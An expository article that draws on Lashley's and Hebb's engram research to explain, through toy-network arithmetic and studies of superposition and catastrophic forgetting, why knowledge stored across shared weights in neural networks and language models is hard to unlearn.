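# Distributed memory in the brain and in neural networks, and why trained knowledge is hard to remove

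## What it means to store a memory across many connections

Distributed memory stores each item as small changes in a large number of connections. Each connection usually also carries a little of many other items. Brains appear to keep much of what they learn this way, and so do artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. *In Search of the Engram in LLMs*, a 2025 essay from ICLR Blogposts, compares the difficulty of finding a fact inside a language model to the long search for memories in animal brains. People who try to delete a fact or a skill from a trained model often find that it comes back, and the likeness to the brain suggests that this happens because no single location holds the item. How far this explanation holds depends on what "distributed" and "removal" mean in each case.

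### Connections and training

The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another across connections called synapses, whose strength can change with learning. Neuroscientists generally consider these changes the main physical basis of memory.

An artificial neural network roughly imitates this arrangement. It has units instead of neurons, and weights instead of synaptic strengths. Each unit holds a number called its activation, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The program multiplies each sending unit's activation by the weight of its connection, and the receiving unit adds up the results. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative weights inhibit it. Large language models have billions of weights, which store what the models learn in training.

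A weight in a model corresponds only loosely to a synapse. In *Amnesia and Distributed Memory*, McClelland and Rumelhart pointed out that two neurons may share several synapses; a connection in their model stands for the combined strength of all of them. They also noted that a real neuron generally either excites its targets or inhibits them, while a unit in a model can do both.

Training sets the weights, and nobody decides which weight will hold which fact. The program feeds the network an example and compares its output with the desired output. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes every weight slightly in that direction. After a very large number of repetitions, the errors become small. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described this method for networks with extra layers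 of units between input and output. Language models still learn by versions of it, using stretches of text as examples and the next word or piece of a word as the desired output.

Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a trained model, with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Many methods for removing knowledge are a kind of fine-tuning.

### One place, many places, shared places

Seeing a rose or a grilled steak can bring its smell to mind. *The Appeal of PDP*, the opening chapter of a 1986 work on neural network models, uses these two examples to show how a small network stores memories.

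Under local storage, each memory has its own place. One connection might link the sight of roses to their smell, and another would do the same for steak. Cutting the rose connection would leave the memory of steak intact.

The network in the chapter has four units for sight and four for smell, with a connection from every sight unit to every smell unit, sixteen in all. The sight of a rose is a pattern of activation over all four sight units, and the link to its smell is stored across all sixteen connections, an arrangement called distributed storage. This alone would make the link tedious but not difficult to remove, since anyone with a list of the connections could set them to zero.

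Now the network learns the steak with the same sixteen connections. Each weight becomes the sum of the weight required for the rose and the weight required for the steak, and the network still returns the right smell for each. Storing many memories in the same connections is called superposed storage. Setting the weights to zero would now destroy both memories. Removing only the rose requires knowing how much it contributed to each sum, which can't be determined from the sums alone.

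Writers often use "distributed" to mean both properties together. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines it as a scheme in which many elements represent each thing and each element helps represent many things. The paper contrasts this with a filing cabinet, which holds a literal copy of each item. In a distributed network, an inactive pattern exists nowhere, and the connections only allow the network to produce it again when a suitable cue arrives.

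Their account also explains how a network can store a new memory without wiping out the old ones. Learning changes a very large number of weights very slightly. The effects of these changes add up for the pattern being learned. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and some hinder, so they mostly cancel out, but for a related pattern they do not. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do, because the two animals have similar patterns. Hinton and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it lets a network generalise. It also makes it harder to remove the fact about chimpanzees without affecting what the network predicts about gorillas.

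A distributed memory does not have to be spread across the whole brain or network. Hinton and colleagues expected different parts of the brain to handle very different kinds of thing, with distributed storage inside each part, which they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". What an artificial network learns can also be quite concentrated. ICLR Blogposts describes a 2023 experiment in which Panigrahi and colleagues copied 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights into the same model from before fine-tuning. The result reached over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. However, 0.01% of a billion weights is still 100,000 weights, and the experiment does not show that the copied weights do nothing else.

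### The engram and the models of 1986

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change that carries a particular memory an engram. Richard Semon, a German zoologist, introduced the word in a 1904 book. The English translation, *The Mneme* (Semon, 1921), defines an engram as a lasting, mainly latent change that a stimulus leaves in the "irritable substance", meaning living tissue that responds to stimuli, especially nerve tissue. Semon coined new terms because the everyday words for memory had misleading associations, and he called the awakening of a latent engram ecphory.

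That separation of the trace from its revival has lasted. *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* uses Moscovitch's modern definition, in which an engram is necessary for a memory but not sufficient for one to appear. Semon also believed that offspring could inherit engrams, and he wanted a single principle to cover memory, habit and heredity. Over the following decades, scientists kept the word "engram" but dropped much of the rest of his theory. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, for example, wrote of engrams without mentioning Semon, according to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*.

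The American psychologist Karl Lashley revived the term "engram" in his 1950 article *In Search of the Engram*. Drawing on 33 years of research, including many experiments that removed brain tissue from trained animals, he concluded that memories are spread within functional areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, rather than localised. Donald Hebb, whom Lashley had mentored, had proposed a mechanism in 1949: neurons that are active together strengthen their connections and so form lasting groups, or cell assemblies. The parallel distributed processing models of 1986 turned these ideas into working programs. *The Appeal of PDP* acknowledges a debt to both men. It describes Lashley as perhaps too radical and too vague, but says he captured the essence of distributed representation when he wrote that "there are no special cells reserved for special memories". It also replaces the simplest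 form of Hebb's rule with more sophisticated rules, because the simplest form can learn a whole set of patterns only if they are completely uncorrelated.

The two kinds of memory store are alike partly because network designers borrowed the idea from brain research rather than discovering it independently. The borrowed design may not have the same consequences in a different machine.

### What counts as removal

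Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen material, a definition that *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) credits to Cao and Yang in 2015. The material to remove is the forget set, and the rest of the training data, which the model should keep, is the retain set. Training a new model from scratch on only the retain set meets the definition by construction, and this retrained model serves as the standard for methods that need less computation.

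Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore state the standard in terms of probability distributions. Exact unlearning requires that the unlearned model have the same distribution as the retrained one. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to some tolerance τ:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

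Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained model, and 𝓛 is the distribution of each model over the random choices made in producing it. Dist is the researcher's chosen measure of difference, which can compare weights or behaviour.

This standard concerns data, and only indirectly knowledge. If a fact in the forget set also follows from the retain set, the retrained model will have it, so perfect unlearning leaves it in place. In that case, a model that refuses every question on the subject fails the standard by withholding too much. Unlearning can also remove too little. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematical problems, which might stop answering those problems but keep a general reasoning skill it got from them. If the retrained model would lack that skill, the influence of the forget set remains.

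The standard is hard to apply to large language models, because unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for these models. It uses a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the chosen content and should preserve everything else.

The forget set can also be hard to identify. Someone who wants to remove a song from a model may not know which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus contributed to the model's memory of it (a token is a word or part of a word). Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that forget sets built by matching the text often gave weak results. A selection that took the evaluation into account almost completely stopped the model from continuing the requested text,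 but it also damaged content that nobody had asked to remove.

These difficulties come from the difference between suppression, which stops knowledge from showing in behaviour, and erasure, which leaves nothing recoverable in the connections. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most methods that adjust weights using gradients, the error-reducing directions used in training, suppress knowledge rather than erase it. The paper also recognises a middle state, in which the internal representation is weaker but not gone. The usual procedure, which helps to explain why suppression is common, minimises a sum of two terms, one that rewards forgetting on the forget set and one that penalises errors on the retain set. If the forgetting term depends only on outputs, either suppression or erasure will satisfy it. According to *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, true removal often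 requires changing all of a model's weights, which is difficult at scale and may make the model less useful.

### The argument from brains to networks

Written out in steps, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Brains store memories in a distributed way.
2. Memories stored in this way resist removal.
3. Artificial neural networks store knowledge in a distributed way.
4. So trained knowledge resists removal.

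Philosophers call this an analogical argument. It starts from a known similarity between a source (here the brain) and a target (the network), and infers that the target shares a further feature of the source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such arguments can support a conclusion to varying degrees but never guarantee it.

The brain comparison is no longer much use for predicting whether trained knowledge will be hard to remove, because researchers have tested models directly. Yoon and colleagues list work in which rephrased questions, a little extra fine-tuning, or merely storing the weights at lower precision brought back material that a model had supposedly forgotten. The comparison is now useful only as an explanation, which is the stronger claim that trained knowledge resists removal *because* its storage is distributed.

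The analogy needs the shared property to cause the resistance in both systems. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set a similar condition in 1966. She required that the relations within the source be causal, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the target. Having many similarities is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but we can't infer from this that congruent line segments are found together.

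Hesse's condition may be too strict for analogies in general. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning, based on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause connecting those properties with attraction to points, but a strong correlation was enough to make the prediction. Explaining why removal is difficult, however, requires the cause.

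A memory might survive an operation on the brain because the brain holds several copies of it, because the surgeon cannot see which synapses carry it, or because it shares synapses with other memories that the surgeon wants to spare. Only the sharing of synapses is superposed storage. The surgeon's inability to see the relevant synapses has no exact counterpart in a model, where an engineer can read the exact value of every weight, although reading a weight is not enough to know what it does.

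"Resist removal" can also change meaning between the premises and the conclusion. For brains, it often means that a memory survives the loss of some tissue, while for models it usually means that nobody can delete one item and leave the others intact. The rose-and-steak network shows the difference. Deleting a few of its connections at random weakens recall without abolishing it, so the store is robust, but this doesn't show whether someone could deliberately remove the rose and leave the steak intact.

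Hesse sorted the points of such a comparison into likenesses, differences and points not yet known. She called these the positive, negative and neutral analogy, terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. As knowledge grows, the neutral points should move into one of the other groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which fitted hydrogen well but failed for atoms with more than one electron. Hesse added that a difference in something essential to the source's causal workings is enough to make an analogy unacceptable. On this view, the comparison of heat with a flowing fluid became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved.

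Brains and neural networks both learn by changing the strength of their connections. Memories share connections in neural networks, and a well-supported hypothesis holds that they do in brains too. However, an engineer can copy a model, reset any weight, and in principle retrain it without the data to be forgotten, whereas nobody can raise the same animal again without a particular experience. An animal's synapses also keep changing after it learns something, while an ordinary model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it further.

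Researchers do not yet know whether a memory that no longer shows is gone or merely out of reach, or whether memories in shared connections are separate enough to remove one at a time. Early evidence from amnesia suggested that superposed storage alone might not settle such questions. Damage to the inner parts of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, can take away recent memories and spare old ones, and many of the lost memories may later return. McClelland and Rumelhart saw that this seemed to contradict a model in which all memories share the same connections. To reconcile the two, they proposed that each change in a connection hardens gradually and, until it has hardened, works only in the presence of a chemical factor. They suggested that the damage depletes this factor, which has no counterpart in language models.

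## How one set of connections holds many memories

Each of the sixteen weights in the rose-and-steak network is the sum of two contributions, one from the rose and one from the steak. Whether the rose's contribution can be removed depends on how the network learned it. Under the simplest learning rule, one subtraction removes it exactly, but under the kind of rule that trains language models, a single item's contribution has no fixed size to subtract.

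### Memories that simply add up

Write the sight of an item as a list of activations x, with one number for each sight unit, and its smell as a list y. Hebb's proposal, in its simplest mathematical form, changes each weight by the product of the activations at its two ends. Presenting an item once therefore changes the whole grid of weights by yxᵀ, which is shorthand for every product of a smell activation with a sight activation. After many items, the grid W is the sum of these changes:

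$$W = \sum_k y_k x_k^{\top}$$

This network is a Hebbian associator. *Perspectives in Memory Research* lists some reasons such models are appealing. One is that the change at each synapse could be determined in a single trial from information available there.

To recall item 1, the network multiplies its weights by the cue x₁:

$$W x_1 = (x_1 \cdot x_1)\,y_1 + \sum_{k \neq 1} (x_k \cdot x_1)\,y_k$$

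The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. It measures how similar two cues are. If every cue has length 1, meaning that its squared entries add up to 1, the first term is exactly the right smell. The remaining terms are crosstalk. Each adds another item's smell, scaled by how similar that item's cue is to x₁.

Crosstalk comes from similarity between patterns, so patterns can share units without interfering. *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on these networks, gives the example of (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Both use all four units, but they are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero, so neither disturbs recall of the other.

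Subtracting y₁x₁ᵀ from W leaves exactly the weights of a network that never learned item 1, which meets the strictest standard of unlearning. This works however many items share the connections and however bad the crosstalk is. No one can work out the rose's share from the weights alone, but anyone who has the rose's sight and smell patterns can calculate it.

Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, tested deletion in a small text model with an additive memory attached. The model read five facts planted in random text and later reproduced them with 82.5% accuracy. Subtracting one fact's contribution cut accuracy on that fact to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other four was 84.1%, if anything slightly better, because there was less crosstalk. This method depends on the memory's codes being fixed and random, so that anyone with the text of a fact can recompute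 exactly what it added. This small demonstration shows that a memory can be spread out, share all its connections with others, and still be easy to delete.

So the second step of the argument from brains to networks, that distributed memories are hard to remove, is false as a general rule.

### Learning from errors

Hebb's rule works poorly when the items to be learned are similar. Suppose a network has two input units and one output unit. Item 1 has the cue (1, 0) and item 2 has the cue (0.6, 0.8). Both cues have length 1, their dot product is 0.6, and both should produce an output of 1. Hebb's rule gives the weights (1.6, 0.8), so each cue produces 1.6 instead, because the other item adds 0.6 of crosstalk.

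The delta rule corrects this by comparing the output with the target and changing each weight by the error times the input, usually scaled down to a small step. In a four-input example from *Learning in PDP Models*, Hebb's rule gives the wrong output for one of the four patterns, even though some set of weights gives the right output for all four. The delta rule comes very close to those weights after 20 passes through the patterns. The method that trains language models descends from this rule.

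Suppose each step in the two-item network corrects the whole error. Starting from zero, item 1 sets the weights to (1, 0). The cue of item 2 now already produces 0.6, so the error is only 0.4, and the rule adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32). This change is much smaller than item 2 would have caused in an empty network, but it still raises the output for item 1 to 1.24. Further rounds correct this, and the weights settle at (1, 0.5), which give exactly 1 for both cues.

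Starting from zero, learning only item 1 would produce the weights (1, 0), and learning only item 2 would produce (0.6, 0.8). These don't add up to (1, 0.5), the weights learned from both items, because the delta rule in effect shrinks each item's contribution to 0.625 of its full size, just enough to cancel the crosstalk. Subtracting item 1's contribution, (0.625, 0), leaves (0.375, 0.5), and the output for item 2 falls to 0.625. To finish the removal, an engineer has to scale item 2's contribution back up to full size, which requires knowing item 2.

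With more items, the size of every contribution depends on the dot products between all the cues. Collect these in a table G, whose entry in row j and column k is the dot product of cues j and k. If no cue is a weighted sum of the others and training starts from zero, the weights settle at:

$$W = \sum_{j,k} y_j\,(G^{-1})_{jk}\,x_k^{\top}$$

When all the cues are orthogonal and of length 1, G⁻¹ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reduces to Hebb's sum. Otherwise, the correction that removes crosstalk from recall also makes the items' contributions to the weights depend on one another. Removing one item changes G, which can change the contributions of all the rest.

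The handbook chapter has a starker example, though it uses it to show how error correction divides the weight among the inputs. A network with four inputs learns to output + for the pattern + + + +. If the only other pattern it learns is − − − +, with output −, the weights settle at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). If the other pattern is − + + +, with output −, they settle at (1, 0, 0, 0). Both networks learn the same output for + + + +, but three of their four weights differ.

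Deleting an item correctly requires more information than the item itself and the trained weights. The weights (1, 0.5) could also have come from item 1 and a different item with cue (0, 1) and target 0.5. Removing item 1 should leave (0.6, 0.8) in the original case but (0, 0.5) in this one. Since the trained weights and item 1 are the same in both cases, no procedure that uses only those can be right in both.

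*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves a limit on methods that use only the model and the forget set. For such a method to work for every dataset and every deletion request, the model must have kept enough information to support each possible retrained model. Otherwise the method needs something extra, such as retained data or a saved record of training. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that exact unlearning in the usual sense requires storing the entire dataset, even for a simple linear classifier. The paper reduces the storage needed by adopting a weaker standard, which only concerns what an attacker could learn from the system after the deletion. These limits apply to methods that must always work, and a particular request on a particular model may be easier.

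An engineer could also train the network to stop producing the answer. The table follows the two-item network through several versions of this.

| What the engineer does | Weights | Output for item 1's cue | Output for item 2's cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on both items | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Then trains item 1's output towards 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Trains item 1's output towards 0 and keeps training item 2's towards 1 | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |
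| Trains a new network on item 2 only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |

Training the network only to push item 1's output towards 0 badly damages its memory of item 2. Training it to preserve item 2 at the same time, a toy version of the usual forget-and-retain procedure, repairs the damage but does not produce the same network as retraining from scratch without item 1. The retrained network would still output 0.6 for item 1's cue, because that cue resembles item 2's, so an output of exactly 0 hints that someone removed item 1.

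*AI Engram* (2026) proposes splitting a trained model's weights into one part per concept, so that an engineer can subtract any combination of parts. This resembles Hebb's simple sum, except that the parts are not independent, because the formula calculates each one from the statistics of all the concepts. Applied at full strength to the two items here, the formula also gives (0, 1.25), which silences item 1 and keeps item 2 intact but differs from the retrained network.

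### Full networks and overwritten ones

Crosstalk also limits how many memories a network can hold. The standard example is the Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other and each memory is a pattern over all the units. Its weights are the Hebbian sum, with each pattern serving as both cue and answer. When such a network receives a fragment of a memory, the active units excite the rest of their pattern and suppress units outside it until the activity settles into the stored memory (Gastaldi and Gerstner, 2024, *A computational framework for memory engrams*).

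Suppose a network has N units, each either +1 or −1, and stores P random patterns. During recall, each unit receives a correct signal of size 1 (after scaling), plus crosstalk from the other patterns. The crosstalk behaves like random noise with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, this is 0.22, and the noise almost never flips a unit. With 200 patterns it is 0.45, enough to flip more than 1% of the units. Those units then send wrong signals to all the others, which causes more errors. The textbook limit for random patterns is about 0.138 per unit, or 138 for this network. Beyond that, recall breaks down for nearly all the stored patterns, not only the latest ones.

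Even when a Hopfield network is too full to recall patterns well, subtracting a pattern removes it exactly and makes the rest slightly clearer. Deletion is simpler still in the modern Hopfield network, which keeps its patterns in an explicit list instead of adding them into the weights. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) relies on the fact that a pattern removed from this list no longer affects retrieval. The retrieval rule is mathematically equivalent to attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on the text in its prompt, so removing a document from the prompt is easy for the same reason. The model has no such list for what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights.

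A network that learns from its errors can lose old memories long before it is full. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to this in 1989, and researchers call it catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), French trained a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations, taught it one more, and then tested one of the original eleven. At least one output unit was almost always completely wrong, with an error above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

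French blamed the forgetting on overlap between the patterns of activation in the hidden units. To test this, he added a training step that boosted the most active hidden units and damped the others, so that each item relied on fewer units. The ordinary network needed an average of 330 training cycles to relearn the lost association. With one boosted unit per item this fell to 81 cycles, and with two to 53. With four or more the benefit disappeared. In general, relearning took longer where the patterns overlapped more. French expected reducing the overlap to have a drawback, because overlap also lets a network generalise from one item to similar ones.

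Networks forget easily, yet people find it hard to make them forget a particular item, because far more changes to the weights will spoil an answer than will cleanly delete an item. Learning a new item often spoils an old answer. Clean deletion must produce the weights, or at least the behaviour, of a network that never saw the item. Training on new material isn't designed to do this. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the new material, damages other items in the process, and may leave enough of the old item for a little relearning to bring it back.

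Developers of language models avoid much of this interference by shuffling the training data, which mixes each subject in with all the others. The trained model's weights are more like the settled weights (1, 0.5) than the first rough steps towards them, because training has repeatedly adjusted each item to fit the rest.

### Superposition in language models

Researchers who study the inside of language models use "superposition" for a related idea about activations instead of stored weights, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property of a text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Many features seem to correspond to directions in a layer's activations, which are particular combinations of active units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation.

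The idea became prominent with the toy models that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. These networks had to compress a set of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the networks learned to fit in more features than the layer had dimensions. A single number can carry two sparse features if one raises it and the other lowers it. The two can then be read by separate units, one responding only to positive values and the other only to negative values. This fails when both features are present at once, but that rarely happens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research since 2022.

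The mathematics is the crosstalk formula again. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, suppose that feature j adds zⱼaⱼ to the activations, where zⱼ is its strength and aⱼ its direction. A later part of the model reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activations with a direction bᵢ. The reading is:

$$\hat{z}_i = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

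Every term in which j differs from i is interference. If at most k features are active at once, a number of units roughly proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one accurately. For a fixed k, doubling the number of units roughly squares the number of features that fit. Such an arrangement exists, but training may not find it. In the toy models of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow networks represented only some features, even when all the features had the same statistics, and only wider networks represented all of them.

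Full-sized language models may work this way, but this is less certain than many descriptions suggest. *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts studies with sparse autoencoders as direct evidence that they do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list, and many of these directions are easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in these models a hypothesis, partly because the same tools can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

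Single units that respond to several unrelated things do not prove superposition either, because they can also arise in networks with enough units for every feature, or when the features are orthogonal but do not line up with the units. A more quantitative argument is based on how models improve with size. One theory of superposition predicts that a model's error will fall in inverse proportion to its width, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 to open-weight language models. However, according to Shi and colleagues, that analysis examined only the final part of each model, which turns activations into predicted words.

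This dispute matters less for removal than one might expect. The two-item network has two inputs, so its items do not outnumber its dimensions, but similar cues and error-driven learning are still enough to entangle them.

Overlapping feature directions add a further difficulty, since changing the activations along one direction also changes the reading of its neighbours. Shi and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who argue that training has the same side effect: strengthening one feature also strengthens those that overlap with it. In their experiment, training a small language model, Gemma-2 2B, on a set of secure and insecure computer code made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Removing the half of the examples closest to the model's "toxic" features cut the number of such answers from 87 to 57, a bigger drop than removing the same number at random.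 Using another language model to pick out the bad examples worked about as well, so the result supports the overlap explanation but doesn't rule out others.

This kind of overlap may reflect how features are related rather than chance. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly attributed such side effects to random overlap and have made little effort to look for a pattern in them. If features overlap because they are related, as with the chimpanzees and gorillas that both like onions, then separating them would remove some of what the model knows.

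### How brains keep memories apart

A brain can't shuffle its experiences in advance, because events happen once and in order. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals solve this problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, stores a new event quickly. It then repeatedly reinstates the memory in the cortex, where the synapses change a little each time. This mixes new memories with old ones, much as shuffling mixes training examples, so the cortex can learn what experiences have in common without overwriting what it has already stored.

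The argument was based partly on artificial networks, which learn the structure in a set of items only if training is gradual and interleaves the items. It also explains why damage to the hippocampus causes the loss of recent memories but not remote ones. The transfer seems to take 15 years or more in some people.

If this theory is right, older memories should be harder to remove. A recent memory depends on fast changes in the hippocampus, while an old one consists of many small changes in the cortex, each made alongside changes for other memories. An ordinary language model has only the equivalent of the slow, cortical system.

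The hippocampus also seems to limit crosstalk by using few cells for each memory, which is called sparse coding. In *Sparse orthogonal population representation of spatial context in the retrosplenial cortex*, Mao, Kandler and colleagues (2017) describe sparse, orthogonal activity as a key feature of the hippocampus that researchers believe increases its capacity for memories of events. They found a similar code in part of the mouse cortex.

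Some of the human evidence comes from epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains before surgery. Certain cells in and around the hippocampus respond to one particular person or place, such as the Sydney Opera House, whether the patient sees a picture of it or reads its name. Gastaldi and Gerstner estimate that about 0.23% of cells in this region respond to any one concept. In a region of 200,000 cells, that is 460 cells per concept, and two unrelated concepts would share only one or two by chance. In Hopfield's original model, where each memory used half the units, two unrelated memories in a network of the same size would share 50,000. Concepts that a person has learned to associate share more, about 4–5% of their cells. The recordings fit the idea that such groups of cells are engrams, but Gastaldi and Gerstner treat this as a hypothesis.

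Memories can share many cells but few strongly boosted connections. In Gastaldi and Gerstner's version of the Hopfield network, a memory strongly boosts a connection only if the cells at both ends belong to it. Two concepts that share 4.5% of their cells would share only about 0.2% of these boosted connections. If someone knew 10,000 concepts, each with a random 0.23% of the cells, each cell would take part in about 23 concepts. Only about one connection in twenty would get a strong boost from any concept, and very few would get one from two or more. These figures are rough, because storing a memory in the model also weakly changes many other connections, and real memories are not random. They suggest that storage in the hippocampus may be much less superposed than storage in a language model, even though each hippocampal cell takes part in many memories.

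*Subspace communication in the hippocampal-retrosplenial axis*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, examined how the mouse hippocampus reuses its cells. Electrodes recorded hundreds of neurons at once while six mice ran back and forth on a straight track. The study looked for patterns of joint activity that linked one brain region to another, after accounting for the influence of a third. It focused on CA1, a part of the hippocampus that receives signals from neighbouring areas and passes signals on to the cortex. According to NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Offer Blueprint for Smarter, More Flexible AI Systems*, about one in four CA1 cells acts as a shared hub. These cells carry most of the incoming signals, and many also carry outgoing ones, but they fire together in different combinations for each direction.

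This looks a lot like superposition, because a single group of cells supports several patterns that stay distinct. NYU Langone Health says the finding hints that the brain may reuse cells to store many memories without mixing them up. The experiment showed something narrower, that the hub cells belonged to both an incoming and an outgoing channel, which is different from holding two separate memories. The electrodes also measured firing, not the strength of synapses. György Buzsáki, one of the study's senior authors, cautioned that results from mice in a controlled setting do not allow firm conclusions about the human brain.

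## What happens when brain tissue, synapses or weights are lost

If a brain spreads each memory over many connections, losing some of them should weaken many memories a little. If each memory has its own place, the same loss should erase a few memories and leave the rest intact. Karl Lashley tested these predictions by training rats, destroying part of the cortex, and measuring what they could still do.

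### Lashley's mazes

Lashley published his best-known results in the 1929 book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. Hungry rats ran enclosed mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys to reach food, and Lashley counted their wrong turns. Some rats learned a maze only after he had destroyed part of their cortex. Other rats learned it before the operation and were retested afterward. Only this second procedure tests a stored memory. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes one such experiment, in which he retested 19 trained rats after destroying between 14% and 50% of the cortex.

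In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley later collected the correlations between the size of the damage and the rats' performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that size predicted performance perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it didn't predict performance at all.

| Blind alleys in the maze | Learning it after the damage | Remembering it after the damage |
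|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.65 | not listed |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The correlation of 0.86 applies to the ability to learn something new. For memory of the same maze the correlation was 0.51, so the size of the damage accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between rats. It accounted for none of the variation in memory of the simplest maze.

Lashley summed up his findings in two principles, quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part of a functional area to carry out the functions of the destroyed parts. Mass action means that performance of a complex function falls in proportion to the amount of tissue lost, wherever the loss is. Lashley did not apply these principles to all of a rat's abilities. The ability to see patterns, for instance, depended on critical areas and showed no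 correlation with the size of the damage. The decline in maze memory was also not smooth from the start, since no rat that had lost less than 10% of its cortex showed a significant loss of the maze habit, and serious loss was rare below 15%.

Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, considered two explanations for such results. The cells that carry a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered", or there might be no specialised cells at all. He preferred the second explanation and called memory "a property of the total mass of tissue". One reason was that rats rarely showed symptoms after he cut the connections between areas of the cortex, unless the cut also destroyed a good deal of tissue.

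A larger experiment gave equipotentiality only partial support. Lashley and Wiley trained 127 rats with cortical damage and 60 intact rats on a maze with eight blind alleys, after each animal had practised on another maze. The intact groups averaged between 23 and 44 errors, and the damaged groups between 266 and 451. Damage anywhere in the cortex slowed learning, but the correlation between errors and the size of the damage was 0.66 for damage mostly within the motor area, 0.58 in the area for bodily sensation, 0.36 in the visual area, and only 0.07 in the auditory area. Lashley and Wiley called the evidence on exact equipotentiality inconclusive. Several rats with extensive damage also learned almost as well as intact ones, and neither the location nor the depth of the damage explained why.

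These experiments again tested learning. When later experimenters tested memory in Lashley's eight-alley maze, they found losses only after damage to the medial frontal and parietal areas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all pieces of cortex are interchangeable.

### Hunter's objection

Walter Hunter, an American psychologist, wrote that Lashley's belief in a central engram for the maze rested on an inadequate analysis of the behavioural data (Hunter, 1930). A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, hearing, touch, and the feel of its own movements, and if it loses one of these it can use the others. A small lesion might therefore do little harm because it removes only one source of guidance, while a large lesion removes several and does a lot. Performance would decline gradually with the amount of tissue lost, even if each kind of guidance had its own small and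 sharply bounded store.

Experiments on the senses gave Hunter some support. In one case cited by Pickett (1952), rats that lost either smell or one other sense still remembered a maze, but rats that lost both did significantly worse. Lashley had tried to rule out such explanations. He and Josephine Ball cut the sensory pathways of the spinal cord and removed external cues once the rats had their bearings. The rats still ran the maze, so he concluded that the habit was controlled from within the brain. Pickett objected that damage to these pathways has little effect even on behaviour that depends on feeling one's own movements, so Lashley and Ball had probably not removed that sense.

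Lashley's better reply came from blind rats, which lost the maze habit when he removed their visual cortex. If the visual cortex mattered only because it receives signals from the eyes, removing it should have done them no further harm. *Radial maze performance in the rat following lesions of posterior neocortex* found the same pattern in a maze whose arms lead out from a centre. Removing the eyes lowered performance slightly, while destroying the visual cortex lowered it greatly, even in rats without eyes.

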